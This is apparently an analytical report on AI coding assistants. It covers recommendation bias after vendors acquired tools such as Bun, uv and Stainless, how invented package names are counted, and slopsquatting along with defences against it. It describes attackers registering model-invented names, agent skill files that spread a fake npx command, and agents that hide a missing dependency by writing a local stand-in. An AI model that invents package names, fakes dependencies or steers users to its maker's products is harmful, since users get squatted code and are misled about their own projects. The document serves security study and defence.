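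On March 19, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Astral, subject to regulatory approval. Astral makes three widely used Python tools, including uv, which installs packages and manages their versions. OpenAI said it planned to support the open-source tools and integrate them with Codex, and Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, promised to keep developing them in the open. Astral has continued its public releases so far, including uv's *Release 0.12.0* (2026) on July 28. In *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI has little record of maintaining open-source projects, but that the licences allow others to copy the code and continue developing it without OpenAI.

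These promises protect the tools and their existing users, but they don't cover how Claude Code or Codex will treat competing tools, which an audit of recommendations needs to establish.

An assistant's maker can also take a product away from competitors by buying it. On May 18, Anthropic (2026) announced its purchase of Stainless, which generated SDKs, the packages through which programs use a company's online service. Anthropic said hundreds of companies relied on Stainless, and Data Phoenix reported in *Anthropic acquires SDK tooling startup Stainless for over $300M* that its users included other AI companies. *Stainless is joining Anthropic* (Rattray, 2026), published the same day, said Stainless would wind down all its hosted products, including the generator. Customers kept the packages they had already generated. An audit of pick shares would miss this harm, because an assistant can't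 pick a product that is no longer available.

OpenAI has made two more deals of this kind. The first was for Ona, formerly Gitpod, which provides cloud workspaces for developers and coding agents. Landgraf reports in *Ona is joining OpenAI* that Ona agreed to the deal on June 11, 2026, and that it closed on August 10. On November 4, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre Computer Company, whose packages for browsing files and reviewing changes were already part of the Codex app. Pierre's open-source projects will stay open source, and the deal still needed regulatory approval when Newsroom America reported it in *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026). An auditor should keep a dated list of such deals, because a model that was a fair control in May may not be one by August if its maker has bought a product in the test.

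Bun and uv are free, and Bun had no revenue when Anthropic bought it, so an assistant's maker gains less directly when the assistant picks one of them than Google does when a model chooses its paid cloud services. The maker could still gain influence over how other people's agents install and run code. A free tool can also lead users towards a paid one. Before the sale, Sumner expected to build a paid hosting service around Bun.

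To test for a preference, an auditor could ask assistants to set up new JavaScript and Python projects without naming a tool, on machines where either all the competing tools or none of them are installed. OpenAI's models can serve as controls for Anthropic's Bun, and Anthropic's models for OpenAI's uv. But a control model might choose a tool less often because a competitor owns it, which would make the owner's assistant look more biased than it is, so at least some controls should come from companies that own neither tool.

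### Innocent causes and deliberate steering

A model may favour its maker's products because it trained on more of the maker's documentation and code. It may also write better code for those products, in which case the user benefits from the choice. With developer tools such as Bun or uv, an agent may learn to favour a tool because the company trained and tested it on machines with that tool installed, even if nobody intended this. Deliberate steering would mean that the company instructed the model, chose training data or set rewards to promote its products.

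VIBench's results fit unintended causes somewhat better than deliberate steering, because the preference varies so much between models. Amazon's Nova Pro favours Amazon, while Nova-2 Lite falls almost 14 points below the controls. A company with a policy of steering its models would probably not have released Nova-2 Lite. The results don't rule out steering in the companies' own coding products, though. Catal and colleagues reached the models directly or through OpenCode and OpenAI's Agents SDK, so their tests would miss any instruction in the system prompt of a product like Claude Code or Codex.

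Several comparisons would help separate the explanations:

- Run the same model in the maker's own product and in an independent harness. If the preference appears only in the maker's product, the cause lies in its system prompt, tools or settings.
- Give the model descriptions of two invented services and swap the company names between them. If the pick follows the name and not the features, fitness doesn't explain it.
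- Run the code. If the model's programs work more often with the maker's service than with its rivals, the preference has at least one benefit for the user.
- Compare a model before and after post-training, where the maker has published both versions. A preference that is already present beforehand probably comes from the original training data.

Because the purchase dates are known, an auditor can also compare models from before and after a purchase. Suppose a maker's older model picked a tool in 20% of runs and its first model after the purchase picks it in 35%, while the controls went from 20% to 25%. The maker's model rose 10 percentage points more than the controls. If the new model's training data ended before the purchase, later documentation can't explain the rise, and the auditor should look at post-training and the system prompt. Even then, the company may have been using the tool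 heavily for months before the purchase. Anthropic adopted Bun for Claude Code in July 2025, well before buying it.

None of these tests can reveal a company's motive. A company that gives its own documentation extra weight in training may want to sell more, or may only want the model to answer customers' questions correctly, and both motives would produce the same recommendations. Telling them apart requires internal records of how the company chose its training data and rewards, which outside auditors rarely see. The motive may matter under competition law, but it makes no difference to a user who gets a worse product.

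## Counting invented package names

An invented package name is one that a model gives for a package that did not exist when it answered. Researchers call this "package hallucination". The install usually fails and the user loses a few minutes, but if somebody has since registered the name, the user installs a stranger's code. Published rates of invention range from zero to more than 60%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers chose their prompts and counted the names.

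### Why models invent names

A language model writes a package name piece by piece, like any other text, and can't look it up without a tool. When the right name was rare in its training data, the model may invent one that fits the usual naming pattern.

Often the result joins parts of real names. Asked for a tool that draws a diagram of a database, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned @dbml/sql-to-dbml, an example from Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. DBML is a real format for describing databases, and real packages exist under the @dbml prefix, but this one doesn't. (Outsiders can't register it, because the prefix already belongs to someone.)

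Models also confuse packages with modules, the units of code inside a package that a program loads. A Python program loads the package opencv-python with the line "import cv2", and Pillow with "import PIL". Those lines are correct, but if a model puts a module's name in an install command, the command may refer to a package that doesn't exist. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes a similar error in which models gave users install instructions for huggingface-cli instead of the correct huggingface[cli]. A researcher has since registered a harmless package under the wrong name.

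A third cause is that models apply a naming convention too widely. Programs built with Ember, a JavaScript framework, load code from @ember/service. That looks like an npm package name, but Ember supplies the code inside its main package. All five models Churilov tested presented names like this as packages.

Simple misspellings explain only a minority of invented names. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, counted how many single-character edits separated each invented Python name from the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were within two edits, and nearly half needed six or more. Real JavaScript packages made up 8.7% of the invented Python names, so the model had given a name from the wrong language. Packages that no longer existed made up 0.17%.

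Of the 104 names that all five models Churilov tested invented, 54 are one edit away from a registered package name, and 81 are within two. This closeness is weak evidence that the names are misspellings, because PyPI and npm now hold about five million names between them.

Models sometimes invent package names that they can recognise as false. When Spracklen and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo names from its own answers and asked whether each was a valid package, it was right roughly nine times in ten. Similarly, the packages models recommend can differ from the ones they use when writing code.

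All 16 models in the 2024 study also invented more names when prompted about questions and packages that had become popular in 2023. Their training data may have contained too little about these subjects, but the gap remained when Churilov gave the same prompts to models with much more recent training data. The 2023 subjects may simply be more obscure.

### From answers to a rate

Spracklen and colleagues prompted models with popular Stack Overflow questions and with tasks that a language model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. Churilov reused both sets of prompts. The models invented 2.3–3.1% of the packages they named in answer to the Stack Overflow questions and 4.8–5.4% of those they named for the machine-written tasks, so an audit should report results for each source of prompts separately.

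Next, software has to find the package names in each answer, and its errors can be larger than the effect being measured. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) first used a program that mistook ordinary English words for packages, and the model they tested appeared to fail on 79% of prompts. Fixing the program lowered this to 57%, and a later version that added a table matching 24 module names to their packages lowered it to 30%. The prompts changed somewhat between versions, but the program evidently caused most of the apparent failures.

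Spracklen and colleagues collected install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output, and then asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the task. They didn't use import statements because a module's name doesn't reliably identify its package. Churilov took names from both the install commands and the import statements in the models' answers. The first method produced about 3.9 names per code sample and the second about 0.7. Churilov treats the resulting rates of invented names as comparable, but a model may invent names more often when asked to list useful packages than when writing a program.

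The auditor then checks whether each name was in the registry when the model answered. Churilov queried each registry in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and classed a name as absent only if every check failed to find it. For names that did exist, he compared the package's creation date with the time of the answer. A name registered after the answer still counts as invented. Names with conflicting or incomplete records go into a separate "unknown" group.

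Some names need removing before the registry check:

- fragments of code or file paths that the software mistook for packages
- modules that come with the programming language, such as Python's math and json
- names that the registry's own rules would reject, for instance because they contain a space
- module names in correct import statements, if they belong to a real package with a different name

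How much each exclusion matters depends on the software. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that counting Python's built-in modules as inventions raised the rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. They conclude that earlier studies overstated their rates by as much, but they measured the 9.4 points in their own tests of small models. Churilov, whose extraction method partly follows the 2024 study's, found no built-in modules among his candidates. Checking for built-in modules takes almost no effort, so there is no reason to skip it.

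Finally, the auditor chooses what to divide by:

rate per mention = invented mentions / all package mentions

rate per answer = answers with at least one invented name / all answers

The rate of invented names per answer is closer to what a user experiences, but it falls when a model declines to write code. Of the five models Churilov tested, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Excluding those answers raises its rate per answer from 2.15% to 3.1%, which is the third highest of the five.

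A few very long answers can dominate the rate per mention. When Djire and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for Rust packages, 63.1% of the names it gave were invented. Averaging the rate of each answer gave 39.8%, because the longest lists contained the most invented names. An audit should publish at least the first two rates, along with the number of answers that contained no code.

### The 2024 baseline

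Most later work starts from a 2025 USENIX Security study by Spracklen and colleagues. It tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 of those cases (19.7%) the package did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 distinct names.

On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. All three commercial models came from OpenAI, so the commercial average may not apply to other companies' models. The lowest rate was GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% for Python, and the highest was CodeLlama 7B's 35.7% for JavaScript. Nearly every model had a higher rate for JavaScript than for Python.

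An invented name is more useful to an attacker if the model gives it repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

The 43% may be partly due to the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters a model's answers. The study's main runs asked about packages at a temperature of 0.01, where a model gives nearly the same reply every time, and the repeat test may have used that setting too. Most models normally run at 0.7 to 1, so an auditor who wants to know how often users would see a name should repeat the prompts at the product's ordinary settings.

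Different models seldom invented the same name. Of the distinct names, 81% each came from only one model, even though the study included several models from the same families.

### Five models from 2026

Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers, one per prompt from each model. The figures below come from the paper's fourth version, dated November 2026, which replaces all earlier versions. The first three percentage columns give the share of package mentions that used invented names.

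| Model | All mentions | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented name | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

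Churilov concludes that the newer models perform about as well as the best commercial models of 2024. He compares them with GPT-4 Turbo's rate of 3.59%, which covers only Python. With JavaScript included, GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 3.76%, slightly worse than Haiku's 3.63%. Gaps this small mean very little because the two studies extracted names differently.

The earlier difference between open and commercial models does not appear in this sample, but DeepSeek V3.2 is the only open model in it. DeepSeek is far larger than any open model in the 2024 study, so its size may explain the improvement better than general progress among open models. Size is not the only factor, because Haiku, the smaller of the two Claude models, did better than Sonnet.

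Python now has a higher rate than JavaScript for every model, the reverse of 2024. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular package names make plausible errors easier. The counting method could also contribute. A Python module often has a different name from its package, and the list Churilov used to recognise such cases covers only about 1,157 common modules, so some correct imports of rarer packages are probably still counted as inventions. This problem hardly arises in JavaScript. Comparing the two languages on install commands alone would show how much it affects the result.

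All five models invented 104 of the same names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These were fewer than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but made up 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. An average rate of invented names does not show this concentration. Two models with the same rate could expose users to very different risks if one repeats a few invented names and the other rarely repeats any, so an audit should also count how often each name occurs and how many models give it.

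### Correcting one model's count

Churilov's first three versions compared the answers with lists of package names from 2025 and treated some module names as packages. The fourth version corrects both errors. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction works like this:

| Reason for removal | Mentions removed | Mentions left |
|---|---|---|
| Count in the earlier versions | | 1,394 |
| Correct import of a package with a different name | 189 | 1,205 |
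| Package already existed when the model answered | 51 | 1,154 |
| Registry would reject the name | 44 | 1,110 |
| Status unknown | 11 | 1,099 |
| Spelling variant of an existing package | 1 | 1,098 |

The corrections remove 21% of the original count and lower Haiku's rate from 4.62% to 3.63% of mentions. Nearly two thirds of the removals are correct imports. A correctly imported module name still counts if it ever appears in an install command, because the installer would fetch whatever package had that exact name.

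The 51 existing packages show why the date of the registry list matters. They were published after the old lists were made but before Haiku answered, so correct answers looked like inventions. The 11 unknowns matter much less, because Haiku's rate would be only about 3.67% even if all of them were inventions. An auditor should still report them, since a larger unknown group could change the ranking of models.

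The final count may still be too high because of the rarer Python modules, or too low because the software missed install commands for tools such as uv, yarn and pnpm.

The corrections also changed the number of names that all five models share. Earlier versions reported 127, but Churilov's stored data gave 139. He then removed 35 names, most of which came from correct imports.

The corrected figures are 104 shared names and 3.6–5.0% of mentions, but many pages still give the earlier figures of 127 names and 4.6–6.1%. One is *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), which appeared on Secure.com in July, before the correction. It also says that 53 of the names were still unregistered in April, a figure that Churilov has withdrawn without a replacement.

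### Small local models

The small open models that some developers run on their own computers, for privacy or to save money, invent package names much more often. Djire and colleagues asked eight such models to list packages for 4,000 tasks in four programming languages. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The share of listed packages that did not exist ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

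Within each family, the larger model invented package names less often. Gemma's rate fell from 38.2% with 1 billion parameters to 18.4% with 4 billion, and the DeepSeek and Qwen families showed similar drops. Rates were generally higher for Ruby and Rust than for Python and JavaScript, the two most studied languages, so an audit of only those two may understate the problem in other languages. The models are fairly old, and the researchers asked them for lists of packages instead of code, so the rates don't describe small models in general.

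Raj and Sahu tested Llama 3.1 8B on 300 Python requests. They counted a request as a failure if the model still gave a suspicious package name after a second attempt. The failure rate ranged from 0% to 10% on routine coding tasks and from 40% to 73% on groups of prompts designed to draw out invented names.

Those percentages overstate how often the model invented names, because the detector also flagged registered packages with sparse public records. Across all the study's runs, half of the 179 flags were for names on PyPI. Some of these may be deceptive lookalikes and others small, honest projects, but Raj and Sahu did not check each one. The study is better evidence that the type of prompt matters than of how often the model invents names.

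### Prompts that invite invention

The rate of invented names measured for a single model can vary widely with the prompts. In Churilov's test, 5.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's Python answers contained an invented name. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found none when they gave the same model 189 ordinary Python tasks built around well-known packages. When they gave it 100 prompts that asked for obscure or non-existent packages, 24 of the answers contained an invented name.

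The study's other five models followed the same pattern. Across all six, none of the 1,134 answers to the ordinary tasks contained an invented name, once the researchers had allowed for module names that differ from package names. Of the 600 answers to the harder prompts, 244 did. This suggests that a developer who sticks to common tasks will see fewer invented names than Churilov's average implies. Invented names could still appear in everyday work, because the benchmark favours famous packages and the study examined only import statements.

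Some prompts already contain a false package name. Djire and colleagues told their eight small models to install and use packages that did not exist. For Mistral 7B, the best performer on ordinary prompts, the average rate rose by 48 percentage points. A model that repeats the user's false name has failed to correct the user, but it hasn't invented the name. An audit should distinguish repeated names from invented ones, for example by recording whether each name appeared in the prompt.

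The wording of such prompts may also matter. In Djire and colleagues' test, 71% of the Python packages that Llama 3.1 8B named did not exist. Raj and Sahu gave the same model ten prompts that named false packages, and it used the requested name only once. It suggested real packages six times and a similar name three times. Ten prompts are too few to confirm this, but the contrast is a reason not to describe a model as generally easy or hard to mislead.

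Prompts that invite errors are still useful for finding as many invented names as possible. According to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), HFuzzer, which automatically generates varied coding tasks, found more distinct invented names than an earlier method. A security team could use it to find names to watch, but not to estimate what ordinary users will see, because it searches for failures.

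### Agents and newer models

These counts mostly describe models that answer once, without tools. A coding agent can look a name up first, or switch packages after a failed install, so the finished project may contain no trace of the invented name. An audit of agents therefore has to record every install command, as well as the packages that remain at the end. It has to include failed commands because the same command will succeed once somebody registers the name.

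Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* compares coding agents, including a set-up with a tool that validates package names. But no one has counted the names agents invent on the scale of Churilov's study. Churilov excludes agents and notes that looking packages up could eliminate invented names.

An agent might also hide a missing package, for instance by writing a local stand-in under the same name. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) examines how agents behave when a project needs packages they cannot obtain, such as packages that require a login the agents lack. Faking a package the project needs is a different fault from inventing a name, but it could also spoil a count, because an auditor who only checks whether the program loads its packages would not notice the fake. Comparing the installed files with the registry's copy would reveal it.

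These rates also don't cover the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Sharma and colleagues tested as agents to see whether they used outdated package versions. Churilov's sample included GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, at its lowest reasoning setting, and DeepSeek may have changed the model behind its service during the test. The best rates from 2024 and 2026 are similar, which is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem, although it doesn't show what their rates are.

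Repeating the count would be fairly cheap, as Churilov's model fees came to about $1,160. A repeat should include new prompts, because the old ones have been public since January 2025 and newer models may have trained on them. It should also run each prompt several times. Churilov ran each only once, so his data can't show whether today's models repeat their invented names as often as older models did.

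## Preventing the installation of squatted packages

Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that models invent, so that people or agents who follow a model's suggestion install it. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov notes, so defenders have to block the install or keep the model from suggesting the name.

Two older attacks also trick people into installing the wrong package, but the wrong name comes from somewhere else.

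| Attack | Source of the wrong name | What a defender can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A person mistypes the name of a real package | A list of popular packages, because the fake name is an edit or two away from one of them |
| Dependency confusion | A company's private package shares its name with a public one, and the installer fetches the public one | The company's own list of private names |
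| Slopsquatting | A model makes the name up | Often nothing, because there may be no genuine package behind the name |

A company can largely prevent dependency confusion by configuring its installer to fetch private package names only from its private registry. No similar setting exists for names that AI assistants invent, which had no previous owner. Filters that flag names similar to those of popular packages catch some invented names, but most differ too much from any real name to be flagged.

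### How often someone registers an invented name

The best figures on whether publishing invented package names attracts squatters come from an accident. On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent PyPI and the security company Socket a list of names that all five of his models invented. He published the list by mistake the next day, and it stayed public until November 7. He then used the mistake as an experiment, comparing how often squatters had registered the published names and the others. He set out the comparisons in a written plan before checking any registry.

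By November 7, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%), 1 of the 104 that all five models share and 24 of the other 2,178. In the main comparison, which used names of similar frequency and length, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5. Churilov therefore found no detectable effect, but the test could reliably detect only a large one, a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The archived copy of the list also had only 20 downloads, so a list that attackers read might have a different effect.

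Not everyone who registers an invented name is an attacker. One of the 25 packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Another was empty, and a third was a placeholder that its publisher described as a name reservation. The other 22 contain files that Churilov did not inspect, so the number of malicious packages is between 1 and 23.

At least 23 other names that the models suggested, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, had hosted malware that the registries removed before the test. Some may have been ordinary typosquats, so this doesn't show that the attackers got the names from a model.

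These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model names a package that someone has registered since the model invented it. If about 4% of package mentions are inventions and people register 1.1% of invented names within six months, the result is

0.04 × 0.011 ≈ 0.00044, or about 1 mention in 2,300

The estimate assumes that people are as likely to register a name that models rarely give as one that they give often. It also counts every registration as a squat. Counting only the package known to have carried malware gives about 1 mention in 57,000. But Churilov's count leaves out any name that somebody had already registered when the models answered in April. A name that models invented in 2024 and an attacker registered in 2025 would therefore look like a correct answer. A mention also does not always lead to an install. The estimate is good enough to show that the risk per suggestion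 is small, but with millions of suggestions a day, even a small risk would produce many bad ones.

### Researchers' demonstrations

Most of the documented cases are demonstrations in which a researcher registered the name before an attacker could. In the best-known one, the security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and then registered huggingface-cli, the wrong install name mentioned earlier. According to Willison, the package had 30,000 downloads in three months. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* reports that the package was empty and that Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the public instructions for one of its projects. The download count overstates the number of people affected, because a single server that reinstalls its packages for every test can produce hundreds of downloads.

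The react-codeshift case shows how an invented name can spread without anyone asking a model for it again. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the name to a single commit from October 2025, which added 47 model-written "skills" (instruction files for agents) to a public project. Two of them told agents to run react-codeshift, a blend of the real packages jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other developers copied the project, and by January 14, 2026, when Eriksen registered the name, 237 repositories contained the instruction. (DZone reports that the name spread to these repositories after the registration, but Eriksen's own account has it there already.)

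Eriksen's package, which was empty and harmed nobody, was downloaded about 74 times on its first day and one to four times on each of the next five days. New packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day from automatic copying and security scans, then none, so Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions. This explanation is plausible, but a dozen downloads are weak evidence for it.

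In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli startup produced much stronger evidence that agents run such packages inside companies (relayed by Schneier, 2026, in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*). They examined llms.txt files, which help AI systems read companies' websites. Across 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms, 120 sites (about 2%) had a file that pointed to a package or web domain nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages under them that reported back when run. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour, and a few dozen others followed. Records of which program had started each install showed that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes were involved.

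Only some of these cases are slopsquatting in the strict sense. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several possible causes, including copying errors, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation made up by a model. The defence is much the same for each, because the agent is trusting a package name that nobody controls.

Code repositories have a similar weakness. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models gave the wrong owner for 92% of recent trending GitHub repositories, and that outsiders could register some of the resulting addresses. The paper calls this attack "HalluSquatting".

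### Criminal use

The evidence of crime is weaker. Churilov reports one clear case of malware registered under a name that models had invented, although its publisher may have come up with the name independently.

*Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours in August 2026. The packages had plausible names like those that models invent, but this doesn't show that a model had suggested them. Comparing them with lists of names that models are known to invent would be a better test. The malicious code ran when a program loaded the package, not through an install script, so npm's new block on install scripts would not have stopped it.

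Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, gives a second-hand account of a near miss at the software firm Softjourn. An agent recommended a package under a name it had made up, and an attacker had registered that name. Softjourn requires engineers to check any package that an AI recommends, and the engineer who checked this one found that its repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads. Many install gates now automate this kind of check.

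### Checking that the package exists

The most common advice is to check that a package exists before installing it. This check is more useful when a model writes the package's name into an instruction file than immediately before an install. A missing package may be harmless when the file is written, but a stranger could register the name within six months. Immediately before an install, the check adds almost no security, because the install fails anyway if the name is missing. No existence check can prevent the installation of a package that a squatter has already registered.

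Checking that a package exists also fails to catch real packages that do something other than what the user needs. A model asked for a Python tool that extracts tables from PDF files may suggest "pip install tabula". Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, looked up that name and found an unrelated package for formatting plain-text tables, last updated in November 2012. The correct package is tabula-py. Schipper also checked four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented package names, and all four existed on PyPI.

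Raj and Sahu conclude that checking whether a package exists misses half of the problem, since half of their detector's flags were for registered names. That share is probably too high. Of the 90 flags for existing packages, 54 were for six names: pil, faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage. All six are the correct module names of well-known packages. The detector checked import lines as well as install commands, and it used its table of module names only when PyPI had no package with that name. It could therefore have flagged a correct "import PIL" as a suspicious package. A better check would flag "pip install tabula" but not "import tabula".

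### Age, downloads and other signs of trust

An install gate can refuse packages that are very new or have few downloads. Download counts are a poor safeguard against slopsquatting because when models keep recommending a package name, their recommendations generate the downloads that help the package pass the gate. Eriksen's package would have passed a 50-download threshold on its first day, and Lanyado's empty package would have passed a 10,000-download threshold within three months.

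A package's age is harder to fake, although an attacker can wait. Churilov gives the registration times of the 24 names outside the shared list. On November 7, the newest was 38 days old, so a 30-day minimum age would have blocked none of them that day. A 90-day minimum would have blocked fewer than half. The rule would have worked better while the packages were new, and its main benefit is giving registries and security companies time to find malware.

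A gate can also check who publishes the package. Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features of a package's name and registry record, and found that a one-line rule did as well. The rule flags a package if it has no listed maintainer or no link to GitHub. Its average F1 score, which combines missed squats and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.99, against 0.98 for the classifier. These scores are weak evidence that the rule would stop real attackers, because each test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names, nobody tried to fool the rule, and adding a GitHub link to a malicious package is easy. PyPI's public data also leaves out most maintainers, so the rule may flag small legitimate projects.

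When a gate refuses a package name, the agent needs another way to find a valid one. In Raj and Sahu's test, asking the same small Llama model again fixed 28 of 114 refused answers. Sending the remaining failures to a larger Llama model fixed only 14 of 85, partly because the two models tended to invent the same names. A model from another developer would probably be a better fallback, though Raj and Sahu did not test one.

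### Waiting periods, allowlists and lock files

A waiting period blocks every release until it reaches a set age, including new versions of established packages. A team might refuse any version published in the past seven days. This also protects against attackers who take over a trusted package and publish a malicious update. It delays security fixes too, so the rule needs an exception for releases that repair a known vulnerability.

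An allowlist permits only approved packages, so it blocks a squatted package even if nobody has noticed the malware, unless a reviewer has approved it. It is the strongest of these defences for a company, but also the most work, because somebody has to answer each request for a new package. If approvals take days, developers will look for ways around the list.

Lock files protect later installs, because an installer that follows one strictly can compare each download with a stored fingerprint of the original. They do not stop an agent from adding a squatted package, because the agent updates the lock file as part of the install. The new name does appear in the proposed change, where a reviewer can question it. However, commands like npx can download and run a package without adding it to the project, so the reviewer may never see the name. The react-codeshift instructions used npx, so a company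 that relies on lock files should also apply its allowlist to such commands.

### Restricting the model to registered names

Whoever runs the model can prevent it from writing an unregistered name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) does this while the model generates its answer. Once "pip install" appears in a block of code, the software compares each possible next piece of text with a list of 706,618 PyPI packages and gives zero probability to any piece that can't lead to a listed name. The model can end the name only when it matches an entry exactly. The restriction lifts when the install command ends.

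Without PackMonitor, between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages recommended by the five small open models did not exist, on prompts designed to elicit such recommendations. PackMonitor reduced the rate to zero for all five. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, an increase of at most 0.6 seconds, and scores on a standard coding test did not change.

The zero follows from the design, since the software allows only names on its list and counts all of them as valid. It doesn't show that the packages are the right ones. A model that was about to invent a name has to write a registered one instead, which may be unrelated or belong to a squatter. For example, "pip install tabula" would pass. Liu and colleagues note that users can supply their own list, and a company's allowlist would give much better protection than the full registry. Their tests cover only pip commands in chat answers, so names in manifests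 and agents' other commands remain unprotected. The method also requires control over how the model generates text, which customers of hosted models usually lack.

### Retraining and other ways to change the answer

Retraining a model on answers without invented package names reduces the problem but can damage the model. Liu and colleagues tested two models that Spracklen and colleagues had retrained. The rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama. But DeepSeek-Coder's success rate on the coding test also fell, from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's fell from 18.3% to 4.3%, a loss of accuracy that few developers would accept. Newer training methods may do less damage, but those that use the registry to decide which names are valid treat an invented name as correct once a squatter registers it. Churilov's 1.1% suggests that this is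 rare so far.

Djire and colleagues tested seven defences that leave the model's training unchanged on eight small open models. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist, averaged over the models, for the normal setting and the three best defences. "Most likely text" means that the model always writes the most likely next piece of text instead of choosing partly at random. In "self-review", the model criticises and revises its own answer. "Retrieval" adds descriptions of registered packages to the prompt.

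| Language | No defence | Most likely text | Self-review | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22% | 19% | 19% | 11% |
| JavaScript | 23% | 18% | 18% | 36% |
| Ruby | 35% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Rust | 38% | 35% | 33% | 13% |
| All four | 30% | 26% | 26% | 18% |

Retrieval had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language (18 in the paper's abstract, but 19 in its table). In JavaScript, however, it made seven of the eight models worse, which suggests a problem with how the researchers searched or indexed npm. Anyone who adds retrieval should test it separately for each registry. Liu and colleagues found smaller effects in Python, with a very slight increase for one model.

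A defence can also lower the rate of invented package names by making the answers less useful. Djire and colleagues scored usefulness by comparing the recommended packages with registered ones that have similar descriptions. Having the model always write the most likely text scored highest and requires only changing a setting, so it is a sensible default for people who run small models themselves.

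When the prompt demanded a non-existent package, retrieval or self-review gave the lowest rate of invented package names in 29 of 32 combinations. With retrieval, Gemma 4B's rate in Python fell from 77% to 11%. In Ruby, however, at least 55% of the names were invented even with the best defence for each model, so an install gate is still necessary for such prompts.

### Names that registries block

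Registries can protect users of every model by blocking dangerous names. When npm removes malware, it can put a harmless placeholder under the same name, as it had for the 13 npm names with a malware history in Churilov's data. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some spelling variants as the same name. In the spring, these rules made well over half of the PyPI names on Churilov's earlier list unavailable to outsiders, though that count predates his corrections.

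No registry could reserve every name that a model might invent, but a small share of the names accounts for many of the inventions. Blocking the 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study invented would cover a large part of those models' inventions and inconvenience almost no one. The list would need regular updates as models change. Blocking a name also prevents honest developers from using it, so they need a way to request its release.

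### The cost to new packages

New legitimate packages, like squatted ones, start with no history and few downloads. Blocking unknown packages protects users, but it also protects established packages from competition. If agents do most of the installing, a download threshold can keep new packages out, because they can't get enough downloads until agents install them. A minimum age requirement is fairer, since any package will eventually meet it. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that their classifier would wrongly flag new legitimate packages for months after publication.

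Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 packages in a quarter that the company has not used before. Of these, 960 are well established and 40 are less than 90 days old. Of those 40, 38 are legitimate and 2 are squatted. A gate that blocks every package under 90 days old stops both squatted packages, but it also stops the 38 legitimate ones. If the gate instead sends all 40 to a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take less than seven hours in total. The legitimate packages can then be approved, and both squatted packages are still stopped if the reviewer recognises them.

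For most companies the review is worth the time. Where nobody is available to do it, a short waiting period with no download threshold does the least harm to newcomers. Several other measures reduce the harm further:

- Apply the strictest rules to names that the model recalled from memory. A user who names a new package deliberately has probably found it somewhere else, although the user may only be repeating another chatbot.
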